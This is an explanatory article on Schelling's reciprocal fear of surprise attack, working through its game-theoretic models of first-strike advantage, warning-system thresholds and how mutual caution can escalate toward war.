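# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack: how two cautious sides make each other quicker to strike

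## What is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack?

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a danger that arises when two armed sides would both prefer peace but striking first is an advantage. Either side may start a war it does not want because it suspects that the other is about to strike, and the other's only reason for striking may be the same suspicion.

Thomas Schelling, the American economist who named the problem, introduced it with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But the man who fires first will probably live, so each has to wonder whether the other is about to fire. The burglar may fire because he thinks the householder wants to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects *him* to shoot. Schelling (1960) remarked in *The Strategy of Conflict*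 that self-defence becomes ambiguous when each man fears that the other will shoot in self-defence.

The same problem can arise without guns. Schelling found it in two business partners who could each run off with the joint funds, and in a gang under police pressure, whose members may kill one another to prevent informing, or inform to avoid being killed. The economist Rajiv Sethi (2012), in *Reciprocal fear and castle doctrine*, applied the idea to homicide in general. If some people become more willing to kill, others become more willing to kill them pre-emptively, so a law that widens the right to kill in self-defence can endanger the people it was meant to protect.

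Schelling trained as a macroeconomist in the 1940s, building models of national income, and wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* in London between February and April 1958, while on leave from Yale, as the historian Benjamin Wilson (2019) recounts in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, printed the paper that spring. Schelling (1958) wanted to know whether two players who reason correctly and both understand their predicament could still fall victim to it. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, and in 2005 Schelling shared the Nobel prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann.

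The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), written for the prize, traces the underlying idea to Xenophon in the fourth century BC, as Schelling himself did. It also names a 1959 essay by the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter as Schelling's inspiration, which is hard to reconcile with Schelling's paper having come out first.

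### Four outcomes

Schelling gave each side two choices, to attack or to hold back. He set the value of no war at 1. A side that attacks while the other holds back achieves surprise and gets *h*; its victim gets −*h*. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning or losing, so each gets 0. One side's payoffs are then:

| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 1 | −*h* |
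| **This side attacks** | *h* | 0 |

The first-strike advantage, measured here by *h*, is what a side gains by attacking before the other does, compared with suffering the first blow or fighting on equal terms. The numbers are positions on a scale of preference, so a positive *h* means only that winning a nuclear war by surprise is better than an even fight, not that anyone would enjoy winning one.

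When *h* is below 1, peace is the best outcome for both sides, better even than a successful surprise attack. Game theorists call a game with this ranking a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so a hunter who doubts his companions does better to chase a hare, a smaller meal that he can catch alone. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis, applies the story to states that would all be content with the status quo but still fail to preserve it. The game has two equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides hold back if each expects the other to hold back, and both attack if each expects an attack.

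Two better-known games look similar but work differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it, exploiting a cooperative partner brings a higher payoff than cooperating. In Schelling's numbers, that means an *h* above 1. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so a side would attack even if it knew its opponent was harmless and had no fear of being attacked.

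In chicken, the worst outcome is that both sides attack. The Academy's example is two countries that claim the same territory and must each decide whether to mobilise. If only one mobilises, it takes the land without a fight. If both do, war is likely, which each country considers worse than losing the land. A country that expects its rival to mobilise therefore does best not to mobilise, so fear makes it more cautious. The stag hunt is the only one of the three games in which a side would leave a peaceful neighbour alone but attack one it fears.

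Schelling started from the preferences of a stag hunt, and in his account the prisoner's dilemma appears only after the danger of attack has passed a critical level. The two games are easy to confuse. Jervis himself, in a later essay that Wilson quotes, described Schelling's treatment of surprise attack as a prisoner's dilemma.

Schelling thought that rational players in a stag hunt have nothing to worry about if they have no doubts about each other, since both can see that peace is best. He built this assumption into his analysis, though the Academy points out that not all game theorists agree with it. Schelling also allowed for an exception when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because a player may then attack to be on the safe side.

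### The chance at which attacking pays

How much doubt does it take? Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks. A side that attacks gets *h* if the other holds back and 0 if it does not, so on average it gets

(1 − *p*)*h* = *h* − *ph*.

A side that holds back gets 1 if the other does too and −*h* if it does not, for an average of

(1 − *p*) − *ph*.

The term −*ph* stands in both expressions and drops out. Attacking is better when *h* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is to say when

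*p* > 1 − *h*.

If *h* is 0.5, the critical chance is 50%, and a side should hold back unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If *h* is 0.9, the critical chance is only 10%. A side that thinks there is a 15% chance of being attacked would then value attacking at 0.765 and holding back at 0.715, so it should attack even though it believes there is an 85% chance that its opponent will do nothing. If striking first brings no advantage (*h* = 0), the critical chance is 100%, and fear alone never justifies an attack.

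In a footnote, Schelling gave a more general form of the rule that explains these figures. If a side attacks an opponent that did not intend to attack, it loses the difference between peace and a successful surprise, 1 − *h*. If it waits while the opponent attacks, it loses the difference between an even fight and a defeat, *h*. It should attack when the odds of the opponent attacking, *p*/(1 − *p*), exceed the first loss divided by the second. At *h* = 0.5 the two mistakes are equally bad. At *h* = 0.9 waiting wrongly is nine times as bad as attacking wrongly, so the side should attack once the chance of being attacked exceeds one in ten.

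Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND and later famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, worked out a parallel rule. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the chance of being struck at which Strike and Wait are equally good the "critical risk", and wrote it as

(value of no war − value of striking first) / (value of no war − value of striking second).

With Schelling's payoffs this gives (1 − *h*)/(1 + *h*), which is about 33% at *h* = 0.5 and about 5% at *h* = 0.9. These figures are lower than Schelling's because the two men made different assumptions about striking. In Schelling's table, a side that attacks an attacker gets only an even fight. Ellsberg's *p* is the chance that a side that waits will be struck during some coming period, and a side that strikes now prevents that strike and gets the full value of going first. Which model is better depends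 on whether there is still time to strike before the other side does. In both models, the critical chance falls as the first-strike advantage grows.

Ellsberg's version also shows how a weapon can backfire. His example was a proposal to place American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. A well-planned Soviet attack could destroy them on the ground, so they would do little to blunt it. But they would do a great deal of harm in an American first strike, which would make waiting much more dangerous for the Soviet Union. In the numbers above, lowering the value of striking second from −0.9 to −2, with everything else unchanged, cuts the critical risk from about 5% to about 3%. The missiles would also make a first strike more attractive to the United States, and Soviet planners could be expected to notice. So a purchase meant to strengthen deterrence could give the Soviet Union more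 reason to fear an American strike and also lower the level of risk at which it would strike first.

### Evidence and thresholds

The rule depends on *p*, which no side ever knows. A side has only evidence, such as a radar echo, an unusual troop movement, or a burglar's hand shifting on his gun. Schelling's example was a warning system that has to tell bombers from seagulls. It can miss an attack by mistaking a bomber for a seagull, so that the attack arrives unopposed. It can also raise a false alarm by mistaking a seagull for a bomber, setting off a "retaliation" against a country that has done nothing. More money and better engineering can reduce both errors, but with the equipment it has, a side can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

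A side chooses a hostility threshold, the amount of evidence it requires before it treats the other side as attacking and strikes. The rule for *p* shows where the threshold should lie. If a side puts the chance that an attack is under way at one in a thousand before any alarm, then with *h* at 0.5 it should strike only on a signal at least 999 times as likely during an attack as on a quiet day. With *h* at 0.9, a signal 111 times as likely is enough. If relations worsen and the side starts from one chance in a hundred, then with *h* still at 0.9 it should act on a signal only 11 times as likely during an attack, which it would have been right to ignore a month earlier. The radar and the seagulls have not changed, but the side is now more dangerous to its neighbour because it is responding sensibly to a greater risk to its own safety.

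In 1958 this was a practical matter. American officials remembered Pearl Harbor, and President Eisenhower had told reporters in 1954 to imagine its effect multiplied. Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND had argued in 1956 that the best way to protect the Strategic Air Command's bombers was to get them off the ground within minutes of an alarm. By October 1957, according to Wilson, its commander was placing up to a third of the force on fifteen-minute alert. Wohlstetter wrote that a force that responds to ambiguous evidence will respond to false alarms, but one that ignores false alarms may also ignore a real attack. His remedy was a procedure called "fail-safe", under which bombers would take off on a warning, fly to an agreed point and go on to their targets only if they received a further order.

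That protects a country against acting on its own false alarm, provided the other side can tell a precaution from an attack. When the National Security Council heard about the procedure in April 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviet Union, unsure what the flights meant, might launch its own weapons in reply. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, publicly raised a similar possibility that month. He had read a press report that American bombers had taken off in response to meteorites and birds on radar. He asked his audience to imagine that Soviet bombers also took off, and that the two fleets sighted each other over the Arctic. Each side would then conclude that war had begun.

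Schelling thought the costs of nuclear war so far exceeded any gain that neither superpower was likely to choose one. Most analysts of deterrence worried about an enemy who might weigh the costs and benefits and decide to attack, but he thought the danger that needed explaining was a war that both sides blundered into while trying to protect themselves.

Dulles's question shows why that danger is hard to contain. The chance *p* that the other side attacks has two parts. One is the baseline probability that it attacks for reasons unconnected with fear, such as greed, madness or accident. The other is the chance that it strikes on a false alarm, which depends on where it has set its own threshold. If *h* is again 0.9, the critical chance in Schelling's rule is 10%. With a baseline of 4% and a 3% chance of a strike on a false alarm, the total is just under 7% and holding back is the right choice.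 If the other side then grows nervous and lowers its threshold as a precaution, so that the 3% becomes 7%, the total is nearly 11%. Attacking is now the right choice, even though the other side's intentions have not changed.

Well before the total reaches 10%, a side's sensible response is to lower its own threshold rather than attack deliberately, but this adds to the danger that the other side was guarding against. Schelling built more than one model of this feedback loop. Ellsberg suggested, but did not work out, that the interaction matters most when both sides' critical risks are low. Each round of suspicion could be worse than the last, as the burglar story suggests, or the rounds could equally shrink until both sides settle at thresholds somewhat lower than they would like. The outcome depends on how strongly each side's threshold responds to the other's.

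## Does fear of the other's fear multiply by itself?

Schelling's first answer was no. When he turned the burglar story into a model of two calculating players, the rounds of "he thinks I think he will" added nothing to the danger. Later writers often leave this out. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) list "Schelling's dilemma" among the names for the general view that mistrust can push peaceable sides into conflict, but they mention only the example of the armed householder in connection with that name.

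### A series that nothing generates

The obvious way to capture the spiral is to give each layer of suspicion its own probability. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar really prefers to shoot, afraid or not. P₂ is the chance that he thinks the householder really prefers to shoot, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks *he* does, and so on. If any one of these is enough to make him fire, the overall chance is

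1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

Schelling rejected this formula because nothing in it generates the terms. Each term is a separate guess, and a player can make only as many guesses as he has time and stamina for. The result also depends on those guesses. Suppose P₁ is 5%. If every later term is also 5%, the total climbs towards certainty, but if each term is half the one before, the total levels off just below 10%. One could invent a game that generates the terms, for instance by using a roulette wheel to decide who learns what about whom, but it would be a special case. Schelling wanted a model in which each player's expectations followed from the other's.

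### A fixed chance of attacking

Schelling's first attempt gives each side a baseline probability, P, of attacking when it should not. Nothing in the game can raise P, and each side knows both its own P and the other's. Schelling again assumed that two sides who can see that peace is best for both will choose to hold back, so P is the chance that a side attacks anyway.

If *h* = 0.5, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Suppose P is 0.2 on both sides. If both choose to hold back, there is a 64% chance that neither attacks, a 16% chance that only this side does, a 16% chance that only the other does, and a 4% chance that both do. The two 16% outcomes, worth 0.5 and −0.5, cancel out, leaving an average of 0.64. A side that chooses to attack instead will catch its opponent holding back 80% of the time, for an average of 0.4. Both sides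 can therefore see that holding back is better.

The same arithmetic gives the other cases. Each row of the table assumes that the opponent chooses to hold back:

| This side's P | Opponent's P | Value of holding back | Value of attacking | What this side does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | Holds back |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | Attacks |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.14 | 0.10 | Attacks |
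| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 | Attacks, because it knows the opponent will |

When P is 0.8 on both sides, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and only a binding agreement could preserve the remaining 0.04 of the value of peace. The last two rows describe a single encounter between a calm side and an erratic one. The calm side has to attack in self-defence. The erratic side would rather hold back, but it can work out that the calm side will attack, so it attacks too and both get 0. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when both values of P are too high, although Wilson describes this as happening when either one is.

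How high is too high? When the opponent chooses to hold back, the advantage of holding back over attacking is

(1 − own P) × (1 − *h* − opponent's P).

The sign depends only on the second bracket, so peace holds as long as each side's P is below 1 − *h*, the same critical chance as in the simple rule for *p*. A side's own P does not affect the sign because its choice makes no difference when it would attack anyway.

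Suppose one side's P stays at 0.2 while the other's rises slowly. When the other's P reaches 0.49, there is a 41% chance that nobody attacks, and the game is worth 0.26 to the calm side and 0.55 to the erratic one. At 0.51, both attack for certain and both get 0. The danger stays at its baseline until P passes the limit, and then war is certain. Schelling concluded that the higher layers of fear are superfluous, because either the baselines alone are enough to make somebody attack or neither side has anything to fear beyond them. Wilson reports that this disappointed Schelling, who had been looking for a danger that grew gradually.

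One odd result of the model, which Schelling put in a footnote, is that both sides can be better off when one of them loses a military capability. Suppose P is 0.2 for the calm side and 0.6 for the erratic side. Attacking is worth 0.2 to the calm side and holding back is worth 0.12, so both attack and get nothing. But part of what tempts the calm side is the hope of catching its opponent unprepared. If it visibly could not achieve surprise, attacking would be worth 0 and holding back 0.08. It would then hold back, the erratic side would have no reason to pre-empt it, and both would be better off.

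This analysis conflicts with the common view of the nuclear stand-off as a prisoner's dilemma from the start, which Field (2014) takes in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*. Like the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured an immediate attack on the Soviet Union, Field holds that self-interested players must strike first if there is any chance of disarming the enemy. With Schelling's payoffs, that follows only if *h* is above 1 or the baselines are already past the limit.

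### Taking turns

The spiral may need time to develop, so Schelling had the two sides move alternately, with some chance of an irrational attack at every turn, and worked backwards from the last move.

Suppose that chance is 5% a turn and *h* is 0.5. If a side's opponent has thirteen turns left, the side faces a total risk of just under 49%, so it waits. With fourteen turns left, the risk is just over 51%, so it attacks. In a longer game, the opponent foresees that attack and strikes one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the opening move. So a game of thirteen turns each stays at its baseline, while a longer one begins with an attack. The extra turns matter only because they add chances of an irrational attack. If the total risk is fixed at 20%, the outcome is the same whether it is spread over one turn or twenty. Schelling treated each turn as one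 more cycle of "he thinks I think" and found that the cycles themselves contributed nothing.

These figures use Schelling's limit of 1 − *h*. Ellsberg's lower limit, which is a third when *h* is 0.5, fits this version better because a side that strikes on its own turn cannot run into an attack already under way. With that limit, the game would tip after fewer turns, but still all at once.

Working backwards also requires each player to know what the other knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), in a game of only four moves, the first player must know that the second knows that the first knows that the second knows the rules. Longer games require more layers of this knowledge. Schelling had removed such nested thoughts from the probabilities, but players still need them to solve the game this way.

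Taking turns can help in a way that his model could not show, because he assumed that two sides who both prefer peace will choose it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky do not assume this in their version of the model. With his payoffs, they find the same limit of 1 − *h*, but even below it war can break out simply because each side expects it. This self-fulfilling war disappears if the sides move in turn, the second seldom misreads the first's move, and the first is not too mistrustful. The first side can then hold back and count on a well-meaning opponent to do the same.

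### Where fear does grow by degrees

Schelling also described three kinds of player who do aggravate each other gradually. One shoots from nervousness, without comparing payoffs. The more he expects the other man to fire, the more his hand shakes, and the more likely he is to fire himself. The other man sees this and grows more nervous in turn.

Schelling mentioned a pair of equations for this without writing them out, but a simple rule shows the effect. Suppose each man's chance of shooting is 4% plus half the chance he sees of the other shooting. Starting from 4%, the chance rises to 6%, then 7%, then 7.5%, and settles at 8%. Mutual adjustment has doubled the initial danger, so the multiplier is 2. If each man instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, the multiplier is 10 and the chance settles at 40%. If he adds the whole of it, the chance keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Schelling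 noted that doubt can also reduce the danger. If the householder knows that the burglar may have wet ammunition or have forgotten to load his gun, he has less reason to shoot.

A theory about hands that shake with fear describes physiology, but the question was whether rational players could fall into the same trap. A player who calculates has no reason to become slightly more likely to shoot as the danger grows. He holds his fire until the danger passes the limit, then shoots.

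A group can behave differently from a single decision-maker, even if every member calculates. Imagine a council of five whose members would favour attacking once the chance of being attacked passed 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% respectively. In a crisis only three of them, chosen at random, reach the meeting, and the majority decides. If the chance of being attacked is 7%, only one member favours attacking, so the council never votes for war. At 15%, two members favour it, and there is a 30% chance that both are in the room. At 25%, three members favour it, and the chance of a vote for war is 70%. Each member's threshold stays fixed, but the council becomes more likely to attack as its fear rises, which gives a rival council reason to do the same. Schelling thought real governments were much like this. What they decide in a crisis can depend on who is present, which studies are finished and how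 forcefully somebody argues.

He built the second half of his paper on the remaining case, a single rational player who relies on an imperfect warning system. The player responds to danger by lowering the hostility threshold, which causes more false alarms.

In all three cases fear changes the *probability* of an attack, whereas in the fixed-probability model it could only change a decision. A side's reaction function gives its chance of attacking for each level of danger from the other. Mutual aggravation requires this function to slope, but in the fixed-probability model it is flat up to the limit and then jumps to certainty. Below the limit, a little more danger from one side doesn't change the other's chance of attacking, so the danger can't build between them.

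### When the baselines are not public

The negative result also depends on the assumption that both values of P are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Schelling assumed this because he would otherwise have had to specify each side's guess about the other's P, its guess about the other's guesses, and so on, which would have brought back the endless series. Game theorists had no general method for such problems until John Harsanyi supplied one in 1967–68. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling's book with showing that they needed it.

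The assumption is weak as a description of governments. Schelling himself observed in the previous chapter that a government has strong reasons not to admit to an enemy that it is even slightly prone to false alarms or disastrous errors of judgement.

The mere possibility of a false report can upset this result. Let *h* be 0.5 and both baselines 20%, well below the limit, and let both sides know this. But suppose side A thinks there is a 40% chance that side B has seen a false report putting A's baseline at 60%. B would attack if it believed the report, so A puts its own risk of being attacked at 40% plus a fifth of the remaining 60%, or 52%. Neither side's intentions have changed, and the report may not exist, but A should now strike because it fears B's fear, as in the burglar story.

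That example needs a large doubt, but much smaller ones can be enough. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) studied two groups who each get a private, very slightly inaccurate reading of how much peace is worth. A group whose reading is low enough will attack no matter what it expects the other to do. A group with a reading just above that level can't rule out that its opponent's is just below, so it attacks too. That gives a group with a slightly higher reading reason to worry, and so on. The chain stops only at a reading so high that a group would hold back even if it thought the other side had a 50% chance of attacking.

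Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that when everyone knows the value of peace exactly, peace is possible as long as neither side gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. Once their readings of that value differ, even slightly, the loss from being caught by surprise matters too. Their model runs over many periods, but with Schelling's payoffs, their condition for a single encounter requires *h* to be below 0.5, whereas Schelling needed only *h* below 1. This is an instance of a general theorem for games with two players and two choices, which van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. As the errors in the players' readings shrink towards zero, both make the choice that is safer when they are unsure of each other, even if the other choice would be better for both.

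In the fixed-probability model, the theorem lowers the limit on P from 1 − *h* to 1 − 2*h*. At *h* = 0.3, the highest tolerable baseline falls from 70% to 40%. At *h* = 0.5, no baseline is low enough, so Schelling's own peaceful case, with P at 0.2 on both sides, fails the test. In that case, holding back is worth 0.12 and attacking 0.2 against an opponent who is equally likely to do either.

The theorem requires that some readings be so bad that a side would attack whatever the other did, and that the sides be unable to compare their readings. Under those conditions, fear of the other's fear can start a war at a level of danger that was safe in Schelling's first model. But this fear does not make the danger grow gradually, because at any given reading each side either attacks or holds back.

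## How do two prudent warning systems make each other more dangerous?

In Schelling's second model, each side only sets its hostility threshold and never decides to attack. Because the threshold can move by degrees, a side's chance of attacking can rise gradually with the danger it sees, which was not possible in the first model.

### Two kinds of mistake

For each side, R is the probability that it recognises a real attack in time, so 1 − R is the probability that it misses one. B is the probability that it attacks on a false alarm, and A is its baseline probability of attacking. Schelling wrote B = f(R), where f is an increasing function, because lowering the threshold for alarm raises both R and B.

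The total chance that a side attacks is

P = A + B − AB.

Unlike in the first model, P here includes false alarms as well as the baseline. The last term avoids double-counting occasions when a side would have attacked anyway. If A is 1% and B is 2%, P is 2.98%.

The payoffs are the same as before, with one change. An attack now achieves surprise only if the victim's warning system fails; otherwise the two sides fight on even terms, which is worth 0. If a prime marks the other side's quantities, attacking a quiet opponent is worth (1 − R′)*h* on average, and being attacked while quiet is worth −(1 − R)*h*. Each side therefore wants to maximise

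V = (1 − P)(1 − P′) + P(1 − P′)(1 − R′)*h* − P′(1 − P)(1 − R)*h*.

The first term is the chance that neither side attacks, multiplied by the value of peace, which is 1. The second is what this side gains when it attacks alone and achieves surprise, and the third is what it loses when the other side does the same.

Suppose a side lowers its threshold slightly. If the other side is attacking, this helps, because an even fight becomes more likely and a defeat less likely. If the other side is quiet, it hurts, because peace may end for no reason. At the best threshold the two effects balance:

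(slope of f) × [(1 − P′)(1 − (1 − R′)*h*) − P′(1 − R)*h*] = P′*h*(1 − B).

The slope of f is the extra false-alarm risk that a side must accept for a little more reliability. The square bracket is the loss from each false alarm. Usually the side gives up peace, worth 1, for an attack on a quiet opponent, worth (1 − R′)*h*. The small term subtracted at the end covers the lucky case in which the opponent was attacking after all. The right-hand side is the benefit of extra reliability, which grows with the danger P′ and with the value of surprise. The side's own baseline A has dropped out, as it did in the first model.

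Suppose *h* is 0.5, both sides recognise 90% of attacks, and the chance of being attacked is 1%. To recognise one more attack in every hundred, a side should accept a rise in its false-alarm rate of at most about 0.005 of a percentage point. This limit is almost proportional to the chance of being attacked, so if that chance doubles to 2%, the limit roughly doubles too.

Solving this condition for every level of danger gives the side's reaction function, which shows its best B for each B′. The function normally slopes upwards, but it need not, because an opponent with a more sensitive warning system is also harder to surprise, which makes a mistaken attack on it worse for the attacker.

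### Where the adjustments lead

Schelling imagined each side watching the other's current settings and resetting its own to suit. The simplest case is a straight line,

B = b + sB′,

where b is the false-alarm chance that a side would accept if the other never raised a false alarm, and s is the slope of its reaction function. If the two sides are alike, the arithmetic is the same as for the two nervous gunmen, although these sides are calculating. Both settle at b/(1 − s), so a b of 1% grows to 2% with s at 0.5 and to 10% with s at 0.9.

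When the sides differ, the *product* of their slopes determines whether they settle. If it is below 1, the adjustments shrink and the sides settle, so one side can overreact without causing a runaway if the other is calm enough. Suppose b is 1% for both sides and the slopes are 0.5 and 1.5. The second side adds 1.5 points for every point it sees, but the product is only 0.75, and they settle at 6% and 10%. If the calmer side's slope rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the product becomes 1.05 and the process runs away, even though that side still reacts by less than it sees.

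The multiplier comes from the same product. If something raises one side's b while the other's stays put, the first side's false alarms eventually rise by the initial increase times

1/(1 − product of the slopes).

Suppose both slopes are 0.9 and a new, more anxious commander adds one percentage point to one side's b. That side ends up 5.3 points higher. The other ends up 4.7 points higher, although nothing in its own equipment, command or intentions has changed. With both slopes at 0.5, the increases are only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

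Real reaction functions may be curved, in which case the condition applies to their slopes at the resting point. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, showed that for identical players a multiplier appears whenever their choices are strategic complements, meaning that when one player does more of something, the other wants to do more of it too. More than one resting point is possible only if the reaction function has a slope of at least 1 somewhere. Two countries with the same weapons and the same intentions could then be stuck in a nervous state when a calm one was also possible.

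Schelling gave no numerical example and did not draw the graph that his argument describes. Wilson solved the equations for a case with arbitrary numbers. He set *h* at 0.4 and the baselines at zero, and let B = 0.4 + 0.3R, so that even a side that recognises no attacks has a 40% chance of a false alarm. If both sides start there, each side's best reply raises its chance of a false alarm to 51%, then 58%, then 62%, until it settles at about 68%. Each side then recognises 92% of attacks. Because the baselines are zero, neither side ever attacks on purpose, so the only attacks to recognise are the other side's mistakes. The chance that neither side attacks falls from 36% to about 10%.

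This outcome is mathematically stable because the two sides would return to it after a small disturbance. The danger has stopped growing, but both sides remain on a hair trigger. Neither can do better by raising its threshold alone, though both would be safer if both raised theirs.

The same loop can also make both sides calmer. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, used it to distinguish a force prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. His example was keeping some bombers in the air at all times. Even if this causes more accidents than keeping them on the ground, a country whose bombers cannot all be destroyed at once has less need to act on an ambiguous signal, and its opponent, knowing this, has less reason to be jumpy. In the model's terms, a practice that raises A a little may still reduce the total danger if it lowers b on one side and, through the loop, B on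 both.

### A model borrowed from economics

Schelling had used this mathematics before, in economics. In John Maynard Keynes's theory, an increase in investment raises national income by more than the amount invested, because one person's spending is another's income. If people spend 80% of each extra pound they receive, an extra pound of investment raises national income by five pounds. The formula is 1/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of extra income that people spend, here 0.8. Keynes's followers called it the multiplier.

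Wilson found that the surprise-attack model drew heavily on Schelling's earlier work in economics. In a 1946 article on wages, Schelling had described an economic system without a finite multiplier as "explosive". In 1958 he wrote that his system of two warning systems would be "stable or explosive", depending on the numbers. In the surprise-attack paper, the equilibrium is stable if the curve for the side on the horizontal axis crosses the other from below. Schelling had applied the same test to a well-known model of economic growth in 1947, found that the lines crossed the wrong way for stability, and dismissed the model's equilibrium as virtually irrelevant.

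The resemblance is strong, but the evidence for borrowing is circumstantial. Before he died in 2016, Schelling corresponded with Wilson, but he never recognised a connection between the two bodies of work. He could also have met a pair of mutually reinforcing equations outside economics. In the first chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* he praised a 1957 essay by the mathematician Anatol Rapoport about Lewis Richardson's theory of war, which treats arms races in a similar way. But Schelling had been using the technique for a decade by then, so he hardly needed to learn it from Rapoport.

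Wilson thinks that Schelling also adopted an attitude from Keynesians of his generation, who rejected any unstable model because the real economy was evidently stable. That inference is much weaker for nuclear deterrence. By 1958 two nuclear powers had coexisted for only nine years, and nine quiet years are little evidence of how strongly each would react to the other in a crisis. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson went further, saying that strategists often used the idea of stability to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

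Each side treats the other's current setting as fixed when it chooses its own. This assumption comes from economics, where Augustin Cournot used it in his nineteenth-century model of two competing producers. William Fellner, who taught Schelling when Schelling was an undergraduate, had pointed out that each firm keeps wrongly expecting its rival not to change. A firm will eventually begin to doubt its own rule, and the model's curves will no longer describe what it does.

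The objection applies to the account of step-by-step adjustment, but the equilibrium doesn't depend on that account. Schelling also considered a version in which both sides choose their thresholds once, each knowing what equipment the other has but not how it has set its threshold. The same pair of thresholds is an equilibrium here too, because each is the best reply to the other. This version is arguably closer to real military practice, where the rules for interpreting an alarm are secret.

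The path also matters less than it seems to for another reason. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Roberts and Milgrom (1990) studied a broad class of games that includes models of arms races and bank runs. They showed that players who adjust or learn in any of a wide range of ways end up between the lowest equilibrium and the highest. If there is only one equilibrium, players who learn in cleverer ways than Schelling's will also reach it. If there are several, the result limits the danger but doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

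### An invented example

A constructed example shows how thresholds move when both sides have noisy sensors. Suppose each side gets a single reading. Readings average 0 if the other side is quiet and 2 if it is attacking, and in both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 1 is equally likely in either case, while a reading of 3 is about 55 times as likely during an attack as when the other side is quiet.

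Let the baseline be 1% on both sides, and let *c* be the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a missed attack. A side that puts the chance of attack at *p* should strike when the reading exceeds

1 + ½ ln[*c*(1 − *p*)/*p*].

When *c* = 0.3, a side that worries only about the 1% baseline sets its threshold at 2.70, which gives it a 0.35% chance of a false alarm and lets it recognise 24% of real attacks. The other side has done the same calculation, so it also has a 0.35% chance of attacking by mistake. When each side adds this to the baseline, the danger rises to 1.35%, the best threshold falls to 2.54 and the chance of a false alarm rises to 0.55%. The next two rounds raise it to 0.66% and then 0.73%, and it levels off at about 0.85%, with each side recognising 35% of attacks. The chance that neither side attacks is then 96%, compared with 98% if there were no false alarms.

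When *c* = 0.1, the first threshold is 2.15 and the first false-alarm chance is 1.6%. Around that level, each extra percentage point of danger from the other side adds about two points to a side's own false-alarm chance, so the chance rises by a larger amount at each reset, to 4.8%, 10.6%, 19% and then 29%. By the seventh reset, each side is more likely than not to attack a quiet neighbour. At higher levels, each extra point of danger adds less than one point, and the process stops at about 82%. By then the threshold is −0.92, which is below the average reading on a quiet day. The warning systems detect 99.8% of real attacks because almost any reading triggers them. The chance that neither side attacks is about 3%.

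Nobody's intentions differ between the two cases. The whole difference lies in how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack, and most of the change happens within a narrow range:

| Cost of a false alarm, as a fraction of a missed attack | Chance of a false alarm at first | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35% | 0.85% |
| 0.25 | 0.46% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.63% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 82% |

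The starting points for 0.25 and 0.2 are nearly the same, but the end points differ by a factor of seven. An observer who saw only the first thresholds would think the two pairs of countries were similarly cautious. Certain attack is also an equilibrium in every row, because a side that is sure it will be attacked needs no evidence to strike. However, sides that start from calm do not reach that equilibrium.

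The example makes several simplifying assumptions. Both sides reset at the same moment and know each other's false-alarm rate exactly. Each side gets one reading and cannot wait for a second. Errors on the two sides are independent, so the same meteor never triggers both alarms.

A fifth simplification, more important than these, is that the example keeps the loss from a false alarm fixed while the opponent becomes more alert. In Schelling's formula that loss rises, because an alert victim is more likely to detect a mistaken attack and fight on even terms. An *h* of about 0.91 makes the loss from a false alarm one-tenth of the loss from a missed attack if the victim never detects the mistaken attack. But with that *h* and the same sensors and baselines, both sides settle at a false-alarm chance of just under 0.5% under the full formula. The climb to 82% therefore happens only if both sides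 treat the loss from a mistaken attack as fixed and ignore whether the victim would detect it.

In Schelling's model, how far the spiral goes depends on the shape of f, which the general argument does not determine. With Wilson's straight-line trade-off, the full formula moves the two sides from 40% to 68%, but with bell-curve sensors and a 1% baseline, it barely moves them. The model therefore does not imply that prudent sides will always push each other close to attacking.

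### Why both would do better with fewer alarms

If the two sides are identical, the second and third terms of V cancel, because what one gains by surprise the other loses. What remains is

V = (1 − P)².

The formula no longer includes reliability, because reliability helps each side at the other's expense and so adds nothing for the two together. False alarms harm both sides, so V is highest when B is 0. Schelling concluded that both sides would do best with no false alarms, even if the only way to achieve this was to have no warning system.

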